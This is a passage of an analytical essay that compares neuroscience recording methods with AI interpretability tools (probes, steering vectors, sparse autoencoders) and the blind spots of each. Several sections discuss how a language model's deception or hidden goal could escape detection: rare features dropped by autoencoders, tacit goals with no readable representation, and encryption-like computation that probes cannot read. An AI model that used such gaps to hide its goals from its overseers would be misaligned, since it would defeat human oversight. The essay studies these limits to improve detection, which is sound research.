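To find out why the two methods disagreed, Siegle and colleagues converted the recorded spikes into the calcium signals those spikes should have produced. Imaged neurons had seemed more selective, responding to a narrower range of stimuli, and the conversion accounted for much of this difference. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the difference in selectivity for moving patterns fell from 0.41 to 0.14. The conversion hardly affected the share of neurons that responded, which also differed between the methods. The researchers attribute that difference mainly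 to the probes, which miss quiet cells and sometimes pick up spikes from neighbouring neurons that are then assigned to the wrong cell. They could match the imaging data to the probe data by discarding the least active 61 to 93 per cent of imaged neurons, depending on the brain area.

Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a larger distortion in the imaging data in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*. Their mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited about 1.3 seconds, and then licked left or right to report the position. In electrode recordings, 31 per cent of neurons in part of the motor cortex changed their selectivity for left or right trials partway through. With two versions of a slow calcium sensor, the figures were 5 and 4 per cent. A faster sensor, used nearer the surface, gave 3 per cent, compared with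 20 per cent for electrodes at similar depths.

Poor spike sorting could have inflated the electrode figures by merging cells with different preferences. But recordings from inside individual cells, which need no sorting, gave a similar result, with 9 of 35 neurons changing their selectivity. Software that estimates spikes from the glow recovered at best about half of the missing cases.

The choice of tool also changed how the activity of the whole population was summarised. Researchers often reduce such recordings to the few patterns that account for most of the variance. In the electrode data, nearly 99 per cent of the variance in the leading pattern reflected how activity changed over the course of a trial. With the slow sensors, the largest source was the difference between left and right trials, at 60 per cent in one data set and 45 per cent in the other. Someone who kept only the leading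 pattern might conclude from the electrode data that the area mainly tracks time, but from the slow-sensor data that it mainly tracks the choice. The imaging data came from only seven mice, but differences between the animals are unlikely to be the main explanation, because Wei and colleagues reproduced most of the discrepancies by simulating the sensors' glow from their electrode recordings.

### The complaint about behaviour

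In 2017, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and four colleagues argued that their field had become so absorbed in new techniques that it neglected the behaviour that brains exist to produce. Better comparisons between instruments would not resolve this complaint. The Atlantic reported the dispute at the time. One of the five, Asif Ghazanfar, spent seven years studying how marmosets call to each other before looking for the circuits responsible. Ghazanfar, who uses the new techniques himself, said that many colleagues start with an impressive technique and ask, "What questions can I ask with that?" He was describing topic bias.

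One example from Krakauer and colleagues is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. Some scientists took this as evidence that the monkey understands the other's intentions, and later linked the cells to empathy, language and autism. Krakauer and colleagues objected that the experimenters almost never tested whether the monkeys understood what they saw. Krakauer contrasted this with his own work on Parkinson's disease, which slows people's movements. In 2007, he asked patients to reach for objects at different speeds and found that they could move as fast as healthy people but were unconsciously reluctant to. Researchers later tested the idea by raising and lowering dopamine in mice with modern methods.

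Rafael Yuste, who develops recording techniques at Columbia University, replied that neuroscientists still do not understand the brain because they have lacked the tools to observe whole circuits. He compared recording one neuron at a time to watching television through a single pixel. The history of the electrode gives him some support, since nobody could study how neurons vary together until they could record many at once. Krakauer answered that replacing "neuron" with "circuit" repeats the mistake, because data about parts do not by themselves explain behaviour. He could point to a 2016 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to the chip that ran Donkey Kong. Although engineers know exactly how the chip works, the methods revealed very little about how it processes information.

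Krakauer's examples show that careful work on behaviour can produce good hypotheses and that neglecting it can produce bad ones, but not how often either happens. Ghazanfar said that leading neuroscience journals reject behavioural studies for "not having enough neuro", which would be a form of reporting bias. But Marina Picciotto, the editor of one such journal, said that a purely behavioural study might belong in a psychology journal. Someone would need to compare submitted papers with published ones to settle the matter.

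### Do new tools drive neuroscience?

Krakauer's complaint assumes that tools strongly influence what scientists do. Bickle (2016), in *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, agrees but welcomes this influence. He argues that the field's revolutions over the previous 60 years came entirely from new experimental tools, including single-cell electrodes, genetic engineering in mammals, brain imaging and optogenetics, which lets researchers switch chosen neurons on or off with light.

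His most detailed case concerns memory. By the late 1980s, many neuroscientists suspected that animals learn through long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons. Richard Morris had given rats a drug that blocks this process. The rats struggled to learn the location of a platform hidden under water but could still learn to find one marked by a visible cue. However, the drug might have disrupted the hippocampus in other ways. In 1992, Alcino Silva and colleagues therefore used gene targeting, which geneticists had developed for other purposes, to disable a single gene involved in strengthening the connections in mice. The mice had impaired long-term potentiation and spatial memory.

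Bickle calls the difficulty that prompts a new tool its "motivating problem". In this case, the question came first, and researchers went to great trouble to get a tool that could answer it. That is close to the opposite of searching under a streetlight, but it doesn't show what later researchers did once the technique became routine.

Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, thinks tools have played only a minor role. Following the historian Thomas Kuhn, he uses "revolution" only for changes that replace a field's basic concepts with incompatible ones. The idea that different parts of the cortex do different things arrived without any new technique and owed much to phrenology, the mistaken theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. Optogenetics changed what experimenters could do but had mostly been used to test existing ideas, and Parker quotes one of its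 developers, Edward Boyden, as saying that it had caused no major paradigm shift.

Parker also observes that scientists on opposite sides of a dispute often used the same tool. In the nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal both studied brain tissue with the stain Golgi had invented, but Golgi saw a continuous network and Cajal saw separate cells. This is good evidence that the stain did not settle the argument. It does not show that the stain was unimportant, since neither man could have made his case without it.

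The discovery that adult mammals grow new neurons is also a less clear-cut example than Parker suggests. Joseph Altman found evidence of it in the 1960s by labelling newly made DNA, but most of the field did not accept it until the 1990s. Parker blames the delay on loyalty to the old view, since Altman already had a suitable tool. But the field accepted the finding after researchers acquired a faster label and better ways to distinguish neurons from other cells, and Parker says that these newer techniques weakened the critics' authority. A suitable tool alone was not enough, but better tools seem to have helped. Much of Parker's disagreement with Bickle is about whether a revolution means new concepts or new abilities.

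Haueis (2022), in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience*, argues that tools and concepts often develop together. Researchers had been testing the frog's optic nerve with small spots of light because they assumed that its fibres signal changes in brightness at single points. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues instead showed frogs a wide range of objects, including dark discs moved with a magnet. Some fibres responded to small rounded shapes moving through the frog's view, and became known as bug detectors. The team had built a better electrode, and electron microscopy had shown that earlier counts of the nerve's fibres were about 30 times too low. But even with the better electrode, the team would probably have missed what these fibres do if they had kept to spots of light.

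Haueis's example from brain imaging is less tidy. Researchers had noticed that certain areas become less active when people perform a task. Attempts to explain this led to the idea of a "default mode network", a set of areas whose fMRI signals rise and fall together at rest. Researchers have since reported it in studies of mind-wandering, memory, depression and Alzheimer's disease, but Haueis notes that there is no agreed account of what it does. Of all these cases, it comes closest to what critics of tool-driven research fear, because it is easy to detect, widely reported and poorly understood, though it may still turn out to be important.

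Haueis's view fits the cases best, including Hubel and Wiesel's, who built on questions the field already had and then found orientation tuning by accident. But Bickle, Parker and Haueis all argue from a handful of episodes, most of them famous successes, and questions that scientists dropped for lack of a tool rarely become famous. We can therefore learn a good deal from the dispute about how tools contribute to discoveries, but much less about whether they draw a field away from something more important.

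### What carries over to AI models

Most of the physical obstacles in this history don't apply to AI models. Electrodes can miss neurons that are quiet or far away, but researchers with full access to a model can read every activation exactly and without delay. They can also run the same text a thousand times, or change any activation and observe the effect on the output. For a better control than scanning a dead fish, they can easily make a null baseline by giving a copy of the network random weights.

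Interpretability still shares neuroscience's problems of analysis. Siegle and colleagues counted a different number of responsive neurons when they changed a threshold, and interpretability researchers also set thresholds and reduce activations to a few leading patterns. The problem of reverse inference also applies almost unchanged. If a sparse autoencoder latent is active whenever a model lies, its activity is poor evidence of lying until someone has checked how often it is active when the model is honest. Lies may be rare, so even a small rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than real detections.

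Complete access does not guarantee a single explanation either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that neural networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. A researcher who disables one may see no change because another compensates, and incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well. Interpretability methods have even produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Yuste's hope that better recordings will lead to understanding is easier to test in AI than in neuroscience, because the recordings are already complete.

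AI researchers may have less time than neuroscientists to correct their mistakes. Neuroscientists took decades to work out what they had missed by recording with single electrodes, but the brains they study stayed much the same in the meantime. AI companies replace their models within months, so a blind spot that takes years to find could affect several generations of models.

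## What each interpretability tool assumes, and what it cannot register

Interpretability researchers can read every activation, so their blind spots come from how they analyze the activations. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders each pick out structure of one particular form, and researchers can predict much of what each tool will miss from its formula alone.

### Probes and the properties people name

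A probe tests only for properties that somebody has named. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tested for more than a hundred properties across a family of language models. The probes would not detect any other property the models relied on.

The labels also limit what a probe's success can show. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect lying, using true and false statements about geography. The probe may learn to recognise falsehoods rather than lies, since a model can say something false by mistake. High accuracy on more statements of the same kind would not show which of the two it had learned.

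A linear probe can also fail on information that the model goes on to use. Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the model needs to know whether they differ. No weighted sum of a and b gives the answer, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. But two neurons in the next layer are enough to work it out:

ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

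This equals 1 when the entries differ and 0 when they match. A probe trained on those two neurons would succeed, so the result depends on which layer the researcher chose.

Shi and colleagues point out that even a successful probe may detect something the trained model ignores, because randomly initialised networks also make many properties of the input linearly readable. Researchers can check whether the model uses a signal by removing it. In one experiment the survey describes, removing a neuron that detects French text raised the prediction loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but removing such a neuron raised it by only 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion.

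### What a difference of averages leaves out

The usual steering vector is the average activation on texts with a property minus the average on texts without it, so a property that leaves the average unchanged produces a zero vector. Suppose two texts with the property give the activations (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and two texts without it both give (0, 1). Both averages are (0, 1), so v = (0, 0), even though the absolute value of the first entry separates the two groups.

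An average can also pick up differences the researcher didn't intend to measure. If the honest texts in a collection happen to be formal and the dishonest ones chatty, v will contain both differences. Adding v to an activation may then change the model's tone as well as its honesty, and the researcher needs better-matched texts to separate the two effects.

Differences of averages work well when researchers already know which properties to include. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Earlier research had identified the properties that matter in this task. Makelov and colleagues computed one direction for each value of each property and rebuilt the model's activations from those directions. The rebuilt activations preserved the model's behaviour,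 and editing them changed its answers much as swapping in activations from another sentence would.

### Why a sparse autoencoder drops rare features

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it has a limited number of latents, and training tends to put them where they reduce the loss most. A short calculation shows which features are likely to be left without a latent.

Take a feature that has strength m whenever it is active and lies at right angles to all the others. Without a latent for it, the SAE fails to rebuild that part of the activation, which adds m² to the loss. Now add a latent of length one that points in the right direction and is active at level f. The loss from this feature becomes

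(m − f)² + λf

where the first term is the remaining reconstruction error and the second is the penalty for using the latent. The sum is smallest at f = m − λ/2, where it equals λm − λ²/4. The latent therefore saves m² − λm + λ²/4, which is (m − λ/2)², each time the feature occurs. If the feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, then

expected gain = p(m − λ/2)²

This holds when m is greater than λ/2. A fainter feature gains nothing from a latent, however often it occurs. With λ = 0.2, some examples are:

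| Feature | Frequency p | Strength m | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0081 |
| Common but faint | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rare but strong | 0.0000001 | 10 | 0.0000098 |
| The same rare feature, in chosen texts | 0.001 | 10 | 0.098 |

The rare feature is ten times as strong as the common one, yet a latent for it gains only about 1/800 as much. The rare feature would need a strength of about 285 to match the common one without becoming more frequent. An SAE with too few latents to cover every feature will therefore drop it. The loss does not depend on what the model does with a feature, so a feature for a decision to deceive gets no more weight than an equally rare and equally strong feature for a misprint.

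Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the dependence on frequency is more general. Some SAE designs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising them, which removes λ/2 from the formula but leaves p. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that when all features are single directions of equal strength, the best use of N latents is to cover the N most frequent features. They note that this agrees with the earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where SAEs learned concepts roughly in order of how often they appear in text.

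Rare features also give an SAE few examples to learn from. Researchers often train an SAE on about 500 million tokens, in which a feature with p = 0.0000001 would occur about 50 times. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports such a case in a collection of bird photographs, where very few birds had purple underparts and the SAE did not learn a latent for them. *Position* (2025), which calls for more consistent SAE features, finds that separate training runs agree more on common features than on rare ones, especially in larger dictionaries.

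A sparse autoencoder can recover rare features if its dictionary is large enough. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses an artificial benchmark with 16,384 known features and the same number of latents, and reports recovery scores of about 0.95 out of 1 for the rarest quarter of features. But nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so researchers can't match the number of latents to it.

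A less demanding remedy is to train the SAE on chosen texts, which raises p. If a researcher collects texts in which the rare feature from the table occurs once in a thousand tokens, its expected gain rises to 0.098, about twelve times that of the common feature. The experiment on GPT-2 small supports this approach. SAEs trained only on sentences from the task performed almost as well as the directions that Makelov and colleagues had built by hand, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. But the researchers also tried more settings for the task-trained SAEs, which may account for part of the difference.

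Choosing the texts requires some idea of what to look for. A team that suspects a model of deceiving users can collect conversations in which it might do so, but a behaviour nobody suspects stays as rare in the training data as before.

### Features that need more than one direction

The calculation above treats each feature as a single direction, but some features seem to need at least two. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle.

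If Monday is day 0, then day k sits roughly at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). A readout along the first axis gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value. Tilting the axis separates them, but no single axis can keep every day next to both of its neighbours, because the first and last days on a line each have only one neighbour.

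A fixed steering vector also cannot move every day on the circle forward by one, because that move is a rotation. The vector that turns Monday into Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives a point well outside the circle, about twice as far from Friday as Thursday was.

Engels and colleagues tried to exclude features that only look two-dimensional. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be two features that vary independently. They looked for features that no rotation could split into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Few features meet this definition exactly, so they measured how close each candidate came.

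They also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and a third model, Llama 3 8B, prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and the models answered 31 and 29 of the 49 versions correctly. On similar questions about months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144 right. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle also represents times between days, with Mistral 7B placing "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday".

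Current tools can still detect the circle. Engels and colleagues found it with SAEs, by grouping latents that point in similar directions and inspecting what each group reconstructed together. They also agree that the circle is linear in a broader sense, since it lies in a plane. A linear probe with two outputs can recover it. Interpreting latents one at a time, however, misses it. Engels and colleagues found few other clear examples, and could not tell whether such features are uncommon or their search was too weak.

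Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied more concepts, including colours, temperatures and years. They trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B. All five spread each of these curved features over many overlapping latents that each covered a stretch of the curve, though a handful could in principle have covered the whole curve. Some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years. The SAEs preserved the shape of the curve, but you couldn't see it from the label of one latent.

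Bhalla and colleagues recovered several curves by grouping latents that tend to be active or inactive together. They also found a feature they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call the method a workaround because many latents respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

Curved features could also make the problem of rare features worse. If adding latents to a common curve keeps reducing the loss a little, training may keep adding them there instead of covering something rare. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, most of an SAE's 100 million latents went to a single curved feature, and the SAE discovered only 3 million features. They do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. The circles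 that Engels and colleagues found vary in this way, which suggests the problem may be mild.

### Each autoencoder design assumes a geometry

SAE designs differ mainly in the rule that determines which latents are active. The standard design uses ReLU, the JumpReLU variant gives each latent its own threshold, and TopK keeps only the k most active latents for each token. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each rule works well only if the model arranges its concepts in a certain way.

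A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. It can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose three concepts lie at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. A latent that is active above 0.5 responds to both the second and third concepts, and no ReLU or JumpReLU latent can respond to the second alone.

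Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points in a plane. They scored each latent with F1, which equals 1 if the latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never got above 0.5 for one closer to the origin that no straight line could separate.

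TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. In a second experiment, with five clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions. A value of k that suited the simplest cluster was therefore too small for the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted much better.

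The researchers then built SpaDE, a design whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. It achieved a perfect F1 score on both concepts in the first experiment. Of the four designs, it also had the most specialised latents on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and on a vision model that processed photographs of ten kinds of object. These comparisons somewhat favour SpaDE, because the researchers designed it for the two properties they were testing and used only concepts that exclude one another. They say it is not the best choice for every purpose.

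The experiments show that a concept missing from one SAE may appear in another. If a ReLU SAE and a JumpReLU SAE both lack a latent for some concept, their agreement is little more informative than either result alone, because both designs rely on flat boundaries.

### Structure that the model does not use

A tool can describe activations accurately but still explain poorly how the model uses them. Suppose ten neurons together approximate the function x², and the next layer uses only a single weighted sum of their outputs. As x changes, the ten outputs trace a complicated curve, and an SAE trained on them may learn latents for different stretches of it. But only the direction given by the next layer's weights matters to the rest of the model, and the activations alone don't reveal it.

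GPT-2 may be a real example. It arranges days and months in circles like the other models, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get. A researcher who found the circle in GPT-2's activations might wrongly conclude that the model can do calendar arithmetic.

The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong units. Suppose a model represents an object's colour and shape separately, each with strength 1, and every object is red or blue and square or round. An SAE could learn four latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for any object. It could instead learn one for each of the four combinations, such as "red square", with only one active at a time. By the formula above with λ = 0.2, the first solution has a loss of 0.38 per object. The second has a loss of about 0.27, because a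 combined latent has strength √2. The SAE therefore does better with combinations, even if the rest of the model reads colour and shape separately. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, warns that enlarging a dictionary may produce more and more of these combinations.

One remedy is an end-to-end SAE, which learns to rebuild activations so that the model's output stays the same, even if the activations don't match closely. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary SAE assigned 593 latents to a group around one high-variance direction, while a version trained partly on the output assigned two. Disrupting that direction after the first token hardly changed what the model wrote, so the ordinary SAE had used hundreds of latents on something that mattered little. However, SAEs trained only to preserve the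 output learned different latents in each training run, and could produce the right output through different computations from the model's own.

Other researchers try to break the model's weights into meaningful parts, since the weights contain the whole computation. So far they have shown this only on models smaller than those SAEs can handle. Weights alone also provide little information about safety, because the same weights could separate spam from ordinary email or one chemical from another, depending on the inputs.

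### Computation without a readable representation

All these tools look for something that the model represents. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether everything a model knows or does must have its own representation. It distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which it describes as well supported, is that many features are directions. The strong version is that all or nearly all features are directions, and finding many examples is not enough to show this.

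The essay uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves in the right way without having such a part. For example, a chess program may move its knights correctly because of many small rules of thumb, with no part that stands for the rule. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move after searching far ahead, the reasons may be spread over the whole search. A bacterium behaves as if it wanted to reproduce, although no part of it stands for that goal.

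If deception or a hidden goal can be tacit, a search for the corresponding latent might find nothing in a model that has it. This would undermine the idea of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. The problem matters less to researchers looking for examples of worrying behaviour, who need only one explicit representation. The essay argues that tacit goals are possible but does not identify one in a language model. Its author would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

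Cryptography proves that a system can compute with information in a form that resists reading. Lampinen and colleagues cite homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, shows how this works for multiplication. It encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. Encrypting 2 × 4 = 8 directly also gives 17, so the computer has multiplied 2 by 4 without handling either number in unencrypted form.

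A system using fully homomorphic encryption can perform any calculation built from additions and multiplications without decrypting the data. The system contains the information it needs at every step, but someone without the key cannot read it with a linear probe or any other practical method. So a system can compute with a quantity that its internal states do not reveal.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as extreme as homomorphic encryption. Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar limits may push brains and neural networks towards simpler formats. Shi and colleagues report a related argument about SAEs, that if reading a feature took a long series of calculations, the model itself might be unable to use it within a few layers. Researchers have yet to test this argument directly.

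### Why linear tools may be looking in the right place

Defenders of linear tools can also argue that a transformer's architecture all but forces it to use linear structure. Its neurons start by computing weighted sums, as a linear probe does. Its attention heads, which move information from one token to another, apply a linear operation to whatever they copy. The final step is also linear. Storing information in a form these parts could not use would not help the model.

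Saurez and colleagues add an argument based on limited space. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but each activation has only 4,096 entries, so the tokens cannot all have directions at right angles to one another. They have to share the space, and the efficient way to do that is to build their directions from common parts. "Dog" and "cat", for example, can both use a direction for mammals.

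Sharing directions need not greatly limit how many features a model can store. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, under reasonable assumptions about sparsity, the number of features a layer can store in linearly readable form grows exponentially with its number of neurons. A model would therefore not have to give up linear structure just to store more features.

If features keep the same direction in every context, the word "France" should point the same way as a phrase such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Saurez and colleagues checked this in Llama 3 8B with countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions. In 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads, depending on the category, the name of a class was more similar to descriptions of that class than to descriptions of the others. They could also classify descriptions without training a probe, by comparing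 them with the class names. This picked the right country out of five 83 per cent of the time, though that figure is for the best of many attention heads. In SAEs trained only on the descriptions, many of the latents most active on the descriptions were also among the most active on the class names, so two quite different methods found similar structure.

However, these tests involve familiar, named categories, which are the concepts most likely to have a direction. The proof assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature in every context, so it cannot show that features without such a readout are rare. Saurez and colleagues also leave open when a feature occupies a single direction and when it occupies a larger part of the space, such as the plane containing the weekday circle.

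They acknowledge another gap, in how attention heads select tokens. A head compares two tokens by multiplying parts of their activations together, which is not a linear operation. Information that affects only this selection may not have the same fixed structure.

The linear final step requires a linear readout for the score of each possible next token, but not for the reasons behind that score. A hidden goal could influence every word a model writes without having a linear readout of its own. Still, many intermediate results probably become linear at the point where a later part of the model reads them, as in the example of the two entries that differ. Probing several layers is therefore more likely to find such results than probing only one.

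## Experiments on systems whose workings are known

Researchers have tested tools for detection bias on a chip that engineers designed, small networks trained on chosen tasks, and artificial data with planted features. They have also applied them to random networks as a null baseline. Such experiments can reveal detection bias and false positives but not topic bias, because the experimenter decides in advance where to point the tool.

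### A games console's processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its wiring in enough detail to simulate it. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to record all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour and each transistor's change from off to on as a spike.

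An engineer would explain the chip in layers. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. The arithmetic unit adds numbers with circuits called adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A satisfying analysis would identify these parts and show how each part's output depends on its input.

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. About half the transistors made no difference. Of the rest, 1,560 stopped all three games when disabled, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors in the last group do general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and each happened to matter to only one of the three games. Someone who knew nothing about chips might mistakenly call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

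The other methods also found patterns that told an engineer little:

| Method | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness |
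| Correlations between transistors | Very weak links between pairs, but strong coordination across many | The interactions are very simple |
| Average activity in a region | Rhythms that differed by region and looked like brain recordings | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
| Predicting one region from another's past | Several correct influences, but none of the accumulator on the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers |

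In the method closest to current interpretability, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip cannot work without these two signals, but one can learn almost nothing from them about how it processes information. Jonas and Kording also mention that they chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, which is a small example of how reporting bias can enter an analysis.

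The recordings were already complete, so more data would not have helped. But the test was fairly harsh, because it covered only a few seconds of three games and Jonas and Kording did not control which instructions the chip ran. They think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that anyone who knew about adders could have searched for them. AI researchers can choose a model's inputs freely, so the study is a better argument against passive recording than against interpretability in general.

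### Two features that matter equally

The chip's parts do different jobs, so the study cannot show whether a method favours some parts over others of equal importance. The experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* were designed to make that comparison. In the simplest one, a small network receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives two answers. The easy answer is a copy of one input, and the hard answer is whether an odd number of four other inputs equal 1. The network has to ignore the remaining 27 inputs.

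The network gave both answers perfectly on examples it had not seen. It computed both from its last hidden layer by the same kind of linear step, so neither feature had a more important role. Even so, the simple feature accounted for over half of the variance and the complicated one for about 5 per cent.

This difference makes principal component analysis misleading. The method is the usual way to reduce activity to the few directions, or components, along which it varies most. The first two components split the examples into two clusters according to the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got every easy answer right but did no better than chance on the hard ones. It needed at least four components to beat chance on those. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later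 components.

Representational similarity analysis was also misleading. This method measures how differently a network responds to each pair of inputs, then checks whether another network shows the same pattern of differences. Lampinen and colleagues report that a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier ones. A researcher who relied on these scores would misjudge which networks compute the same features.

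Probes and steering vectors have much less trouble here. The network's last step is a linear readout of the hard feature, so a linear probe could read it too. The researchers also built a steering vector for each feature. Each vector could flip every answer for its feature without changing the other answers, and the hard feature needed a smaller push. Someone who already knows about the hard feature can therefore find and control it with standard tools, but a search for the most prominent features will probably miss it.

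### Why the easy feature takes up more of the variance

One cause is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first end up stronger. In this network, the easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

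The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways. For example, to tell whether two binary inputs, x and y, differ, a network could use one unit for "at least one is 1" and another for "both are 1", and subtract the second from the first. It could instead use one unit for "only x is 1" and another for "only y is 1", and add them.

| x, y | Do they differ? | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Only x is 1 | Only y is 1 |
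|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair of units has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second pair has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each method discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no formula can convert one set of activations into the other. If all four inputs are equally common, the answer explains only a third of the variance in either pair of units, and the rest depends on which inputs led to that answer. By contrast, x explains all of the variance in a unit that copies x.

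To test this explanation, the researchers counted the variance due to every combination of the four relevant inputs, not just the variance due to the answer. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then accounted for slightly more variance. The two causes together explain most of the difference. The researchers could do this fuller count only because they knew which inputs mattered, and nobody knows this about a hidden goal in a language model.

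A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. Features present in 10 per cent of examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although the network got both right. The researchers suggest that networks learn common features earlier, but part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A signal that equals 1 in a fraction p of cases and 0 in the rest has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one, even if both are equally strong when present.

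The researchers found similar patterns in transformers and image networks, with exceptions. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some small networks trained with dropout, which switches off units at random during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. An analyst therefore cannot correct the bias by assuming complicated features are always weaker than they look.

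### Whether this counts as a bias

One could object that nothing here is biased, because the easy feature really does take up more of the activations. As a result, it takes a larger change in the activations to alter the network's answer for that feature. New classifiers trained on the network's activations also relied more on the easy feature when both features strongly predicted the label.

Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with this objection, but reply that, whatever one calls the differences inside the network, common analyses lead researchers to biased conclusions about what it computes. This seems right for their experiment, where the two features matter equally by design. It is less clear how often the problem arises in real models, where strong features may also be the important ones. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and colleagues of networks trained to classify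 photographs, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the networks' decisions, though complex ones still played a part. If the strongest features are usually also the most important, it is reasonable to start with them.

Intervening on a feature to see whether the network's behaviour changes may not correct the bias, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same biased tools. If someone finds the easy feature in the leading components, flips it and sees the easy answer change, the test correctly confirms that the network uses that feature but does not reveal that there is another to look for. A strong intervention can also mask the effects of other causes, leading the researcher to believe there is only one.

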